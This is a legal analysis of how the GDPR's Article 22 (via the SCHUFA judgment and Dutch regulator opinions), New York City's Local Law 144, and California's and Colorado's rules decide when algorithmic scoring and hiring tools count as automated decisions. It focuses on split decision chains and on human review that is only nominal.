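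OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's post for Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It described its method in broad terms but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

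The lender could not explain its decision, and SCHUFA, which could explain the score, claimed it had made no decision. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether computing the score was itself an automated decision.

The decision here is split between organisations, and probably nobody designed the split to avoid the GDPR. Credit agencies date from the 1800s, as Genicot notes, and exist because lenders want information about people they have never dealt with.

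### Why the Court treated the score as a decision

The Court of Justice began with the word "decision", which the GDPR doesn't define. Article 22 covers acts that have legal or significant effects, and the preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". The Court therefore read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

The second condition was then easily met, because SCHUFA computes its scores automatically and everyone agreed that this is profiling. Any bank employee who looks at the score does so after the decision, so her involvement doesn't make the decision less automated.

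For the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Such a score therefore significantly affects the applicant, even though it is the bank that refuses the loan.

The Court also considered the consequences of treating scoring as only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal as the sole decision. OQ could not demand the logic behind her score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. She could demand it from the bank if the refusal was itself automated, but the bank generally wouldn't have it. The Court saw a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection. It concluded that producing the score is itself automated decision-making where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

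Davis and Schwemer favoured a broad reading of Article 22, but they had identified a problem with this reasoning before the judgment. Legislators included the word "solely" to limit the article's scope, and it no longer excludes anything if each automated step before a human counts as a decision of its own. Davis and Schwemer also cite the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who distinguishes deciding, which means taking a stance towards a person, from the stages that prepare or support a decision. The judgment partly resolves the problem, since a score that a lender merely takes into account stays outside Article 22. But the limit that "solely" used to set now depends on the phrase "draws strongly", which the Court did not define.

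Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, in practice, the duties fall on the credit agency and not just the lender. SCHUFA then needed one of the three exceptions to the prohibition. The only candidate was Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which regulates the use of scores but not their production. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that Paragraph 31 was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to check. Without a valid legal basis, SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition.

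### How strongly is enough

The judgment describes the lender's reliance on the score in three ways: refusal "in almost all cases", a "determining role" and "draws strongly". A bank that turns down nearly everyone with a poor score meets all three descriptions. A bank that turns down 70% of them, and approves the rest after looking at their payslips, arguably draws strongly on the score but doesn't refuse almost everyone. The Dutch data protection authority describes the case as one where the bank practically always follows the score. That is the safer account of the facts before the Court, but the formal answer uses "draws strongly", the loosest of the three phrases, so national courts could accept a lower degree of reliance as enough.

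The refusal rate is a reasonable measure in lending, where many applicants succeed, but a poor one in hiring. The recruiter in the running example picks 10 people out of 1,000, so almost all low-ranked applicants fail even if she never looks at the ranking. Where the ten ranked is a better measure. A recruiter who picked at random would take nine or ten from the lower 950. If all ten came from the top 50, the recruiter either relied on the ranking or independently reached much the same view, and you can tell which by finding out whether she opened the other CVs.

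Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, argues that the SCHUFA test works only if organisations disclose how a score influences the decision-makers who receive it. In her view, the Court could reach its finding because the bank had been open about how it treated poor scores. Without such openness, it is very hard for the person affected, or a judge, to tell whether anyone has broken Article 22.

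Organisations may also misjudge their own tools. Çapkurt describes how Amsterdam's audit office investigated three of the city's algorithms, including one for detecting illegal subletting. The office found that all three involved profiling, although the city had concluded that none did. It suggested that officials and suppliers disliked the word "profiling" because it sounded bad.

### When liability depends on the customer

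Genicot notes that the same score can therefore be a decision when one bank follows it blindly and only information when another weighs it against other evidence. The GDPR requires the scorer to tell people about automated decisions before processing their data, but at that point the scorer may not know who will buy the score or how they will use it. The buyers may include landlords, employers and insurers as well as banks.

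He suggests treating credit agencies' scores as decisions in every case. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act already does something similar for disclosure by requiring agencies to give consumers their scores, for a reasonable fee, whatever the later use. His rule would also remove an incentive for agencies not to ask customers how they use the scores. Under the present test, an agency that asks may learn that it has been making unlawful decisions. But a rule for credit scores doesn't extend easily to every label or rating that one company sells to another.

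The test may not cover the four labelling tools. The employer's formula gives job history at most 10 of 100 points. Full marks on that label would only have tied the applicant who had 60 points with the fiftieth candidate. A court could well find that the employer doesn't draw strongly on that label, and other vendors could make the same argument about theirs.

The spreadsheet produces the total automatically, however, and nobody opens a CV that scores below 70, so under the SCHUFA reasoning the total is a decision made by the employer. It also looks like profiling. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), treats selecting people above a certain amount of money as profiling if the reason is an assumption about the risk they pose, but not if the law sets a different rate at that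 amount. An employer who gives no points to people who average less than 18 months in a job is likewise assuming that they will leave again. The most finely divided version of the split, which might escape the AI Act, therefore remains within Article 22.

The employer would still struggle to explain the result, because it can't see why the skills tool chose "most of those listed". If the vendors only process CVs on the employer's instructions, the GDPR makes the employer responsible for their work, unlike SCHUFA, which decided for itself what to do with people's data. (US courts are dealing with a related question about the liability of hiring vendors.)

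A second judgment, in case C-203/22 of February 2025, made the duty to explain more demanding. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the scorer invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the scorer's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had written in an opinion that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens relies on that the explanation must let the person check that there is a causal link between the method and her result. An employer that combined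 four opaque labels would have to get enough information from its vendors to show that link to the person affected.

### Chains with more than two steps

SCHUFA involved one score and one lender. *Is That Your Final Decision?* had already warned that courts would find it hard to reach clear, fair and consistent interpretations in cases with longer decision chains. Besides selective human input and early automation, it raises the problems of where in the chain to locate the decision and whether an effect must occur to count as significant or only be possible.

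Hildebrandt's review for Jotwell gives an example of why it matters which step counts as the decision. Software estimates how much a person is willing to pay, and a human uses the estimate when deciding on that person's insurance or housing. If only the human's step counts as a decision, Article 22 does not cover the estimate, even though it shaped the offer. After SCHUFA, the estimate may also count as a decision, provided the human draws strongly on it.

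In its October 2024 opinion on tax returns, the Dutch authority treats nearly any choice a system makes that has consequences for someone as a "decision", so the rule's scope depends on how serious those consequences are. It also counts potential effects, citing a 2023 Amsterdam Court of Appeal judgment on the ride-hailing company Ola. A decision qualifies if decisions of its kind can affect people significantly, so a driver or applicant who happens to benefit has the same protection.

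The Dutch tax administration runs every return through selection rules. Returns that match a rule go to an official, and the others produce a tax assessment automatically. Some rules rest on assumptions about groups, such as that first-time homeowners often make mistakes. The authority notes that this profiles everyone, because the people whom the software doesn't flag have simply received a low-risk profile. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions unless those decisions rest on profiling, so a great deal depended on how the authority divided the chain:

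| Step | Does it rest on profiling? | Authority's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Software leaves a return unflagged | Yes | No significant effect, so no breach |
| Software issues the assessment from an unflagged return | No | Lawful, as general administrative law provides safeguards |
| An official issues the assessment after checking a flagged return | The selection does | Outside Article 22 if the check is meaningful |
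| Flagging has further effects, such as repeated checks every year | Yes | May be significant, and then needs a specific law or a change of the rules |

In SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score and the decision based on it as one step, though they looked separate. The Dutch authority did the opposite, separating the profiling of tax returns from their assessment, though the two looked like one step. For unflagged returns the separation seems right, because these taxpayers get the assessment that follows from their own figures and the profile doesn't change it. An employer couldn't use this argument, since a low-ranked applicant loses her chance because of the ranking.

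The flagged taxpayers are the harder case. The authority thinks that extra questions, delay and a greater chance of having mistakes discovered do not normally affect a person significantly. In March 2024, the Dutch state's lawyers had thought it likely that automated selection could have a significant effect, though the cabinet stressed how uncertain they were in a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. Çapkurt sides with the lawyers. She accepts that anyone who applies for money must expect checks, but thinks that whether a check takes place should not depend only on a profiling algorithm.

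The authority does add effects together over time. It draws on the Ola judgment and a parallel one about Uber, in which it mattered that drivers faced a series of decisions, each with consequences for their income. If the software flags a taxpayer every year because it flagged her the year before, she could likewise be significantly affected even if no single check is serious. A firm therefore can't rely on each decision being small if it keeps making them about the same person.

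### Reviewers who do not review

SCHUFA leaves another way around the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, which is to keep a person in the process who does nothing. Such a person doesn't affect how the AI Act classifies a system, but their role can determine whether Article 22 applies. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, quoted by Davis and Schwemer, human oversight doesn't count if it is "just a token gesture".

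The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says more specifically that the human has to come between the automated decision and its consequences, so having a clerk handle the application beforehand is not enough. The reviewer must be able to judge whether the selection was right in the individual case, and must therefore know how the selection rule or algorithm works and influences the final decision. The organisation must be able to account for this if the person affected goes to court. An official who sends an inspector to someone's home because an algorithm selected it, without knowing how, has not intervened meaningfully.

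Çapkurt thinks the authority is wrong about reviewers' knowledge, because Article 22 sets no standard for it. On her reading, the article requires a decision to rest on more than one factor. An official who reads each file from scratch without knowing how the algorithm works protects people better than one who understands it perfectly but always follows it, so Çapkurt has the stronger legal argument. Still, a reviewer who doesn't know what a score leaves out will struggle to notice when it is wrong, and an organisation can document what its reviewers know.

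Çapkurt's example of adequate review is an Amsterdam trial of a tool called Slimme Check ("smart check"), which scored 1,582 welfare applications in 2023 and flagged 408 for investigation. Staff took each flagged case through a checklist of six questions. They looked at whether the tool's three most important data points clearly suggested a problem, and at the applicant's income, assets and residence status. Then they decided whether to pass the case to an enforcement specialist. Çapkurt concludes that these decisions were probably not solely automated. The tool picked out cases worth investigating more effectively than the manual process did, but the city could not rule out bias with certainty and abandoned the tool.

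The US health insurer Cigna is the best-known example at the other extreme. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the company's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022. Software picked out the claims, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in all. At that speed, the recruiter in the running example could nominally review all 950 low-ranked CVs in 19 minutes.

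Cigna disputed the report and described the software as a simple tool that matches codes and speeds up payment. Policyholders sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in California allowed part of the case to proceed. The ruling came early in the case and did not establish how the doctors had worked. The GDPR doesn't apply to these claims, but if the reported figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors had no time to weigh a second factor, and it is difficult to see how they could have passed either the Dutch authority's test or Çapkurt's.

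Most cases will lie between Amsterdam and Cigna, and review time alone won't settle them, because a reviewer may need only a few seconds to see that an applicant lacks a licence the job legally requires. Records of which files she opened and how often she departed from the software's suggestion would be better evidence. An employer that keeps neither will find it hard to prove its compliance, as the GDPR requires it to be able to do.

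### Changes since the judgment

The Dutch government accepted the authority's opinion in December 2024, so public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they meet five conditions. They must investigate and counter the risk of discrimination beforehand, check for it periodically, put meaningful human review before any consequences, avoid other significant effects, and tell people about the selection. Çapkurt objects that only the conditions on human review and other effects affect whether Article 22 applies, and that the others are duties that exist anyway. Struycken (2025), then a junior justice minister, replied to the senate that he saw no sign that the authority's interpretation was less strict than the Court's.

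Practice does not yet seem to meet the conditions. In August 2025 the authority's *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* urged the tax administration to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against the opinion. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues then surveyed 86 Dutch public bodies and held group interviews with 11 for *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2025). Article 22 did not prohibit the tools as those 11 described them. But the researchers did not examine the tools themselves, only 42% of the organisations answered the full survey, and some were still working out which tools they had.

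Many of the bodies also told the researchers that being selected has no effect on how an official then handles a file. If so, the review is probably real. But an organisation whose officials trusted the software without noticing would say the same, and the researchers can't tell from interviews which is true.

In February 2024, the German government proposed replacing Paragraph 31 with a provision covering the production of scores as well as their use. The provision would have barred scorers from using people's addresses, names or social media data. The bill lapsed when parliament's term ended early in 2025.

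The largest potential change is to Article 22. In 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that amended the AI Act. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

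That would have weakened the safeguard, but it would also have made nominal human review less attractive. A company that may openly automate a decision, as long as it explains the result and lets people contest it, has less reason to employ someone to approve refusals without checking them. A real right to contest the decision might also help a rejected applicant more than review by someone who never opened her file.

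The member states seem unwilling to make the change. The Council's presidency circulated a *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the draft under discussion no longer appeared to include the changes to Article 22. The European Parliament must also agree to any final text.

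## New York City's hiring law: coverage only where a tool outweighs human judgement

Coverage under the EU AI Act depends mainly on a system's purpose, and under Article 22 of the GDPR on whether a human really took part in the decision. Under New York City's Local Law 144, it depends on how much weight an employer gives to the output of hiring software. The law applies only if the employer lets that output decide alone, override other conclusions or count for more than any other factor. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by dividing the same influence between two tools.

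### What the law requires

The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers hiring and promotion. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates who live in the city which characteristics the tool will assess.

The audit compares how the tool treats each sex and ethnic group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score, works out what share of each group scored above it, and divides that share by the highest-scoring group's share to get the impact ratio. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an invented example in which software scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. When sex and ethnicity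 are combined, Hispanic men are the highest-scoring group, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to do anything about a ratio of 0.33. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action after an audit, though other discrimination laws still apply. An employer that stays outside the law benefits mainly by not having to publish numbers that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use.

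### The three-part test

The statute covers software whose simplified output is "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", in the wording quoted by Proskauer, a law firm. A simplified output can be a score, a tag, a recommendation or a ranking. Under DCWP's rule, an employer meets this test only if it uses the output in one of three ways:

1. to "rely solely on a simplified output", "with no other factors considered";
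2. as one criterion among several, provided that it "is weighted more than any other criterion in the set"; or
3. "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

DCWP's 2023 slides, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders*, give an example of each. In the first, CV-screening software determines who gets an interview. In the second, software and people both score the applicants, and the software's scores count for more. In the third, people choose ten applicants to interview and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

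According to the FAQ, an employer must comply if a tool substantially helps it screen candidates "at any point" in the hiring process, even if people make the final choice. This is better than the European Commission's draft, under which distance from the final decision can count towards exempting a tool. But the duties begin only once someone has applied for a specific position. The law doesn't cover using software to search a bank of CVs and decide whom to invite to apply, so an employer could do much of its ranking before anyone applies.

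### How the wording changed

DCWP published three versions of the rule. The third part of the September 2022 version covered outputs used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, according to the National Law Review. In December, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) dropped "or modify" and narrowed the technical definition to models whose developers refine them by cross-validation or with training and testing data. The final version of April 2023 removed that technical condition but did not restore "or modify".

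Critics immediately saw the problem with basing coverage on a tool's weight in the decision. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2022) argued that "substantial" ordinarily means considerable or important, so a tool can substantially assist a decision without being the main factor. It warned that requiring sole or primary weight would give companies a loophole. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2023) and the research institute Data & Society (2023) also thought the definition too narrow.

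Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) that employers would describe any use of an algorithm as part of a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor weighs more than the others. The firm wanted DCWP to delete the comparison of weights and restore the words "or modify".

The US Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, wanted DCWP to delete the second and third parts so that the rules covered only tools that decide alone. It feared that the rules would make it harder for businesses to review large numbers of CVs during a labour shortage. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, objected to the notice period in a complaint posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and thought that waiting ten business days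 after each notice would prolong staff shortages. The FAQ largely resolves this complaint by allowing an employer to put a general notice on its careers page, wait ten business days and then use the tool for later vacancies without waiting again.

### Two tools at 40% each

Suppose an employer interviews every applicant and combines three marks out of 100. A tool that reads CVs counts for 40%, a tool that scores an online test for 40%, and the interview for 20%.

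One applicant gets 80 from each tool and 40 in the interview, for a total of 72. Another gets 50 from each tool and 100 in the interview, for a total of 60, and loses even though the interviewer much preferred them. Anyone who leads by more than 25 marks on both tools wins regardless of the interview, because the tools' combined 80% weight makes that lead worth more than 20 points, the most an interview can add.

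The law probably doesn't apply here, even though software carries 80% of the weight. The employer doesn't rely solely on either tool, so the first part of the test isn't met. The second part isn't met either, because the two tools have equal weight and so neither outweighs every other criterion. The third part probably isn't met, because the interviewer gave a mark and never reached a conclusion for the software to overrule.

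Small changes in the weights give odd results:

| Weights | Tools covered on a literal reading |
|---|---|
| One tool 80%, interview 20% | The tool |
| Two tools 40% each, interview 20% | None |
| CV tool 41%, test tool 39%, interview 20% | The CV tool only |
| Two tools 30% each, interview 40% | None |
| Two tools 50% each, no human | None |

The last row is a good reason to doubt the literal reading. Under that reading, each tool counts as an "other factor" alongside the other, so neither decides alone, and a hiring process with no people in it falls outside a law about automated hiring. Courts try to avoid absurd results like this. A regulator could read "a simplified output" as including several outputs taken together. It could also treat the two tools and the formula as one "computational process", the statute's term for what it regulates. Either reading would also cover the 40/40/20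 system, and both would be easier to defend if one vendor sold the tools as a package.

DCWP's guidance slightly supports this broader view. Its slides paraphrase the second part of the test as the "highest weighted factor", which could describe both of two tools tied at 40%. The slides' example also compares the software with the human scores, and each 40% tool outweighs a 20% interview. But the slides can't replace the rule's wording, "more than any other criterion", and neither the slides nor the FAQ discusses two tools that share a decision.

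Lawyers who advise employers read the rule literally. Littler's *New York City Adopts Final Regulations on Use of AI in Hiring* gives equal weighting as an example of a use outside the three the rule covers. Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* says the definition appears to let employers skip the bias audit in any situation it doesn't list. The rule's history supports this reading, because DCWP kept the comparison of weights after reading warnings about this loophole and would struggle to argue now that it meant something broader. The literal reading probably holds for a 40/40/20 weighting but is much weaker for 50/50.

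The third part of the test might still catch some 40/40/20 systems. If the interviewer recommends hiring a candidate but the total score leads to a rejection, the software has arguably overruled her. An employer can reduce that risk by asking interviewers only for a score, not a recommendation. This would have helped less under the September 2022 wording, which also covered modifying a human conclusion.

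The rule also doesn't say how to measure weights. Suppose an interview counts for 60% and a single tool for 40%, but interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80 while the tool's scores run from 0 to 100. The interview then changes most applicants' totals by at most 6 points, while the tool can change them by up to 40. The tool's score largely determines who is chosen, even though the interview has the larger weight on paper. If an employer has no formula and its managers look at everything and form a view, there are no weights to compare.

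One advantage of the narrow test is that some employers will rely less on software in order to avoid the audit, which may be what the city wanted. But a 40/40/20 split lets an employer avoid the audit without relying on software any less.

### The four labels in New York

The four-label system from the running example may not fully escape this rule. DCWP counts tags as simplified outputs, including tags that assign a skill or trait to a candidate. The rule covers the experience tool if it uses machine learning to choose its label, because experience is worth up to 40 points, more than any other criterion. The rule doesn't cover the other three tools.

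This is nearly the reverse of the EU result. In New York the employer would have to audit the experience label, which is close to a plain fact, but not the more evaluative skills and job history labels.

It could also avoid the audit by moving five points from experience to skills, so that each counted for 35. No tool would then outweigh every other criterion. The applicant who had 60 points would have about 61.

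The most finely divided version, in which AI only copies out dates and a spreadsheet evaluates them, seems to fall entirely outside the law. DCWP's definition of a simplified output excludes the results of tools that translate or transcribe existing text, and Gibson Dunn notes that the law explicitly excludes spreadsheets.

### What 391 employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how employers responded to the law. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

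They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

These numbers could be too low or too high. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers email to applicants. Two further reports turned up only when employers replied to the researchers. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they had found in an earlier search for published audits, which may have raised the rate. Most of the others on the list were firms that hire Cornell graduates, and employers of warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently.

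The low rate doesn't show that 373 employers broke the law. One employer might use no hiring software, a second might use the 40/40/20 system and have decided the law doesn't apply, and a third might give a single tool 80% of the weight and ignore the law. Only the third is clearly in breach, but their careers pages would look the same. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The paper also lists other explanations. An employer may not have heard of the law, may be waiting for an auditor, may have put the report somewhere obscure, or may have seen the results and decided to keep them private.

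Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, which suggests that the law changes behaviour in some cases. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. The replies came from a small group that chose to answer, and they don't show how many of the 23 had assessed their tools carefully.

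The published audits also report better results than one would expect. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual threshold for suspecting discrimination. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. This may be a rational choice for an employer, because a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost more than the fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

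Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses or weighs the result. Both 40% tools would then need an audit, and two employers with the same software would have the same duties, which isn't true today. The proposal would also cover tools that have little effect on anyone's application. That seems acceptable for a score, but less so if regulators extended the idea to every label on a CV.

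### The Comptroller's audit and the changes in 2026

DCWP has had little success in telling the three kinds of employer apart. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited its enforcement for July 2023 to June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

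In the best-known finding, DCWP found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company can account for several instances, and "potential" leaves open whether the law applied, so the figure doesn't show that 17 companies broke the law, as people sometimes assume. The gap between one and 17 still suggests that DCWP was missing a lot that a closer look could find.

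According to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, DCWP had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, and those are the employers a regulator needs to find. The public can't see the weights in an employer's formula, and applicants who don't know that software scored them won't know to complain. DCWP's slides advise employers to keep records of their tools and other methods of evaluating people, but only under "compliance tips".

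DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. The law firm tells companies to inventory their hiring tools now. It also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, a power it discusses mainly in connection with consumer law, but DCWP would need a similar power to find out how an employer weighs its tools.

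The three-part test appears unchanged. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which may lead to amendments. Better enforcement would help against the employer with the single 80% tool, but not against the 40/40/20 system if the literal reading is right, because an investigator who saw the formula would have to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

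### California's test: a human who can change the result

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions don't compare weights. They cover any technology that performs computations on personal data to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025). A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, she must meet three conditions:

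- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

In California, the first condition settles whether reviewers must understand the tool, a question on which the Dutch data protection authority and Çapkurt disagree. All three conditions are aimed at human review that is only nominal.

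The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed a broader rule in 2023, covering technology that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review. A March 2024 draft covered scores that the reviewer used as "a primary factor", which had changed to "key factor" by November 2024. Either phrase would have covered split systems better than New York's wording, since a decision can have two primary factors but only one that outweighs all the others. The agency dropped this approach in May 2025 after widespread criticism.

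The drafts excluded everyday technologies such as calculators and spreadsheets but also barred businesses from using them to get around the regulations. In one version's example, spreadsheet formulas that pick which employees to dismiss counted as automated decision-making. On its face, the final definition also covers such formulas, because it includes any technology that uses computation to replace a human decision. When a commenter worried that deleting references to AI would create a loophole, CPPA replied that the regulations apply whatever the technology.

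An employer in California therefore gains little by splitting the software. If the 40/40/20 total automatically determines the winner, the regulations probably apply, because the interviewer contributed a mark but didn't analyse the tools' scores and couldn't change the result. The same applies whether the other 80% came from one tool or several.

A manager who understands the scores, reads them alongside the CV and interview notes, and is free to disagree takes the decision outside California's regulations, even if she follows the software almost every time. In SCHUFA, the court looked at how strongly the bank relied on the score in practice, so the same manager might not be enough under that judgment. California's approach has some merit, since a person who agrees with good software after checking it has still made a decision. But it will be hard to tell her apart from someone who agrees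 without checking.

The regulations have final approval, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. In the running example, the recruiter's careful reading of the top 50 CVs would probably count as human involvement for those 50 people. Her ability to scroll down to the other 950 would not be enough, because the conditions require her to review and analyse. Reviewing those 950 CVs at two minutes each would take her about 32 hours.

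## Colorado's 2026 law: outputs that materially influence a decision

Colorado's threshold is lower than New York City's or California's. From 1 January 2027, its law covers a tool if the output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. That should include both tools in the 40/40/20 system, and probably the spreadsheet in the four-label system. However, the law excludes tools that only summarise or route information, and the draft rules might leave an output uncovered because other outputs count for much more.

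### From the 2024 Act to the 2026 Act

Colorado passed its first AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care, and the legal blog Byte Back (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. It was a substantial factor if its output helped someone make the decision and could change the outcome.

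The 2024 Act never took effect. The AI company xAI sued over it in April 2026, and the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed to a stay of enforcement on 27 April, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act's replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains. What remains in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is mostly about information:

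- Developers must give deployers documentation on a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations.
- Deployers must post a notice that they use the tool.
- Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language.
- The person affected can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
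- Developers and deployers must keep records for three years.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a firm usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. That won't pay for much investigation of how employers combine their tools.

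The law's lighter duties give employers less reason to split decisions, since a covered employer no longer has to pay for an impact assessment. But it must tell each rejected applicant what the software did, and the applicant's lawyer could use that in a discrimination claim, so employers still have some reason to avoid being covered.

The Act also largely exempts health-care providers and health plans that are subject to federal medical privacy law, except when they act as employers. It therefore probably would not apply to batch refusals like those ProPublica reported at Cigna.

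### The two-part test

The Act regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT). It defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The definition doesn't require AI.

The law covers ADMT only if it materially influences a consequential decision. An ADMT output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one that isn't too small to matter. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

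The second part is harder to satisfy than the 2024 test because an output must now actually affect the result, whereas before it was enough that it could have. A regulator can learn what a tool is capable of by inspecting it, but needs the employer's records to learn what the tool did in a particular case.

A tool that supplies 40% of an applicant's total easily meets both parts. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), give an example of what an employer must tell a rejected candidate when an automated score counts as much as the interviewers' scores. In New York, an employer can avoid the law by weighting the scores equally.

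The employer's spreadsheet in the four-label system is also easier to cover under Colorado's Act than under EU or New York law. It takes personal data, computes a total and ranks 1,000 people. The Act excludes spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and don't use machine learning. Nobody analyses anything about the 950 people whose CVs are never opened, though an employer could say that its recruiter analyses the list when she picks from it. On that reading, a spreadsheet would be exempt however much of the decision it made, as long as someone looked at the top rows. If the total counts as an ADMT output, there is no need to add up the effects of the four labels, because the total already combines them.

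### Exclusions with and without a proviso

Some exclusions remove a tool from the definition of ADMT, and others remove an action from the definition of a consequential decision. Several don't apply if the tool scores, ranks or infers something, or otherwise materially influences the outcome.

| Excluded | Does the exclusion lapse? |
|---|---|
| Tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review | No express proviso |
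| Using ADMT to summarise, organise or present information for human review | Yes, if it produces a score, ranking, classification or other inference that materially influences the outcome |
| Narrow procedural tasks and data processing | Yes, if they generate a prediction or inference about the person, or materially influence the decision |
| Routine scheduling, administrative routing and customer service triage | Yes, if they materially influence selection, eligibility, pricing or access |
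| Spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning | No |
| Advertising, search and content moderation | No |
| Fraud prevention, including identity checks | No |

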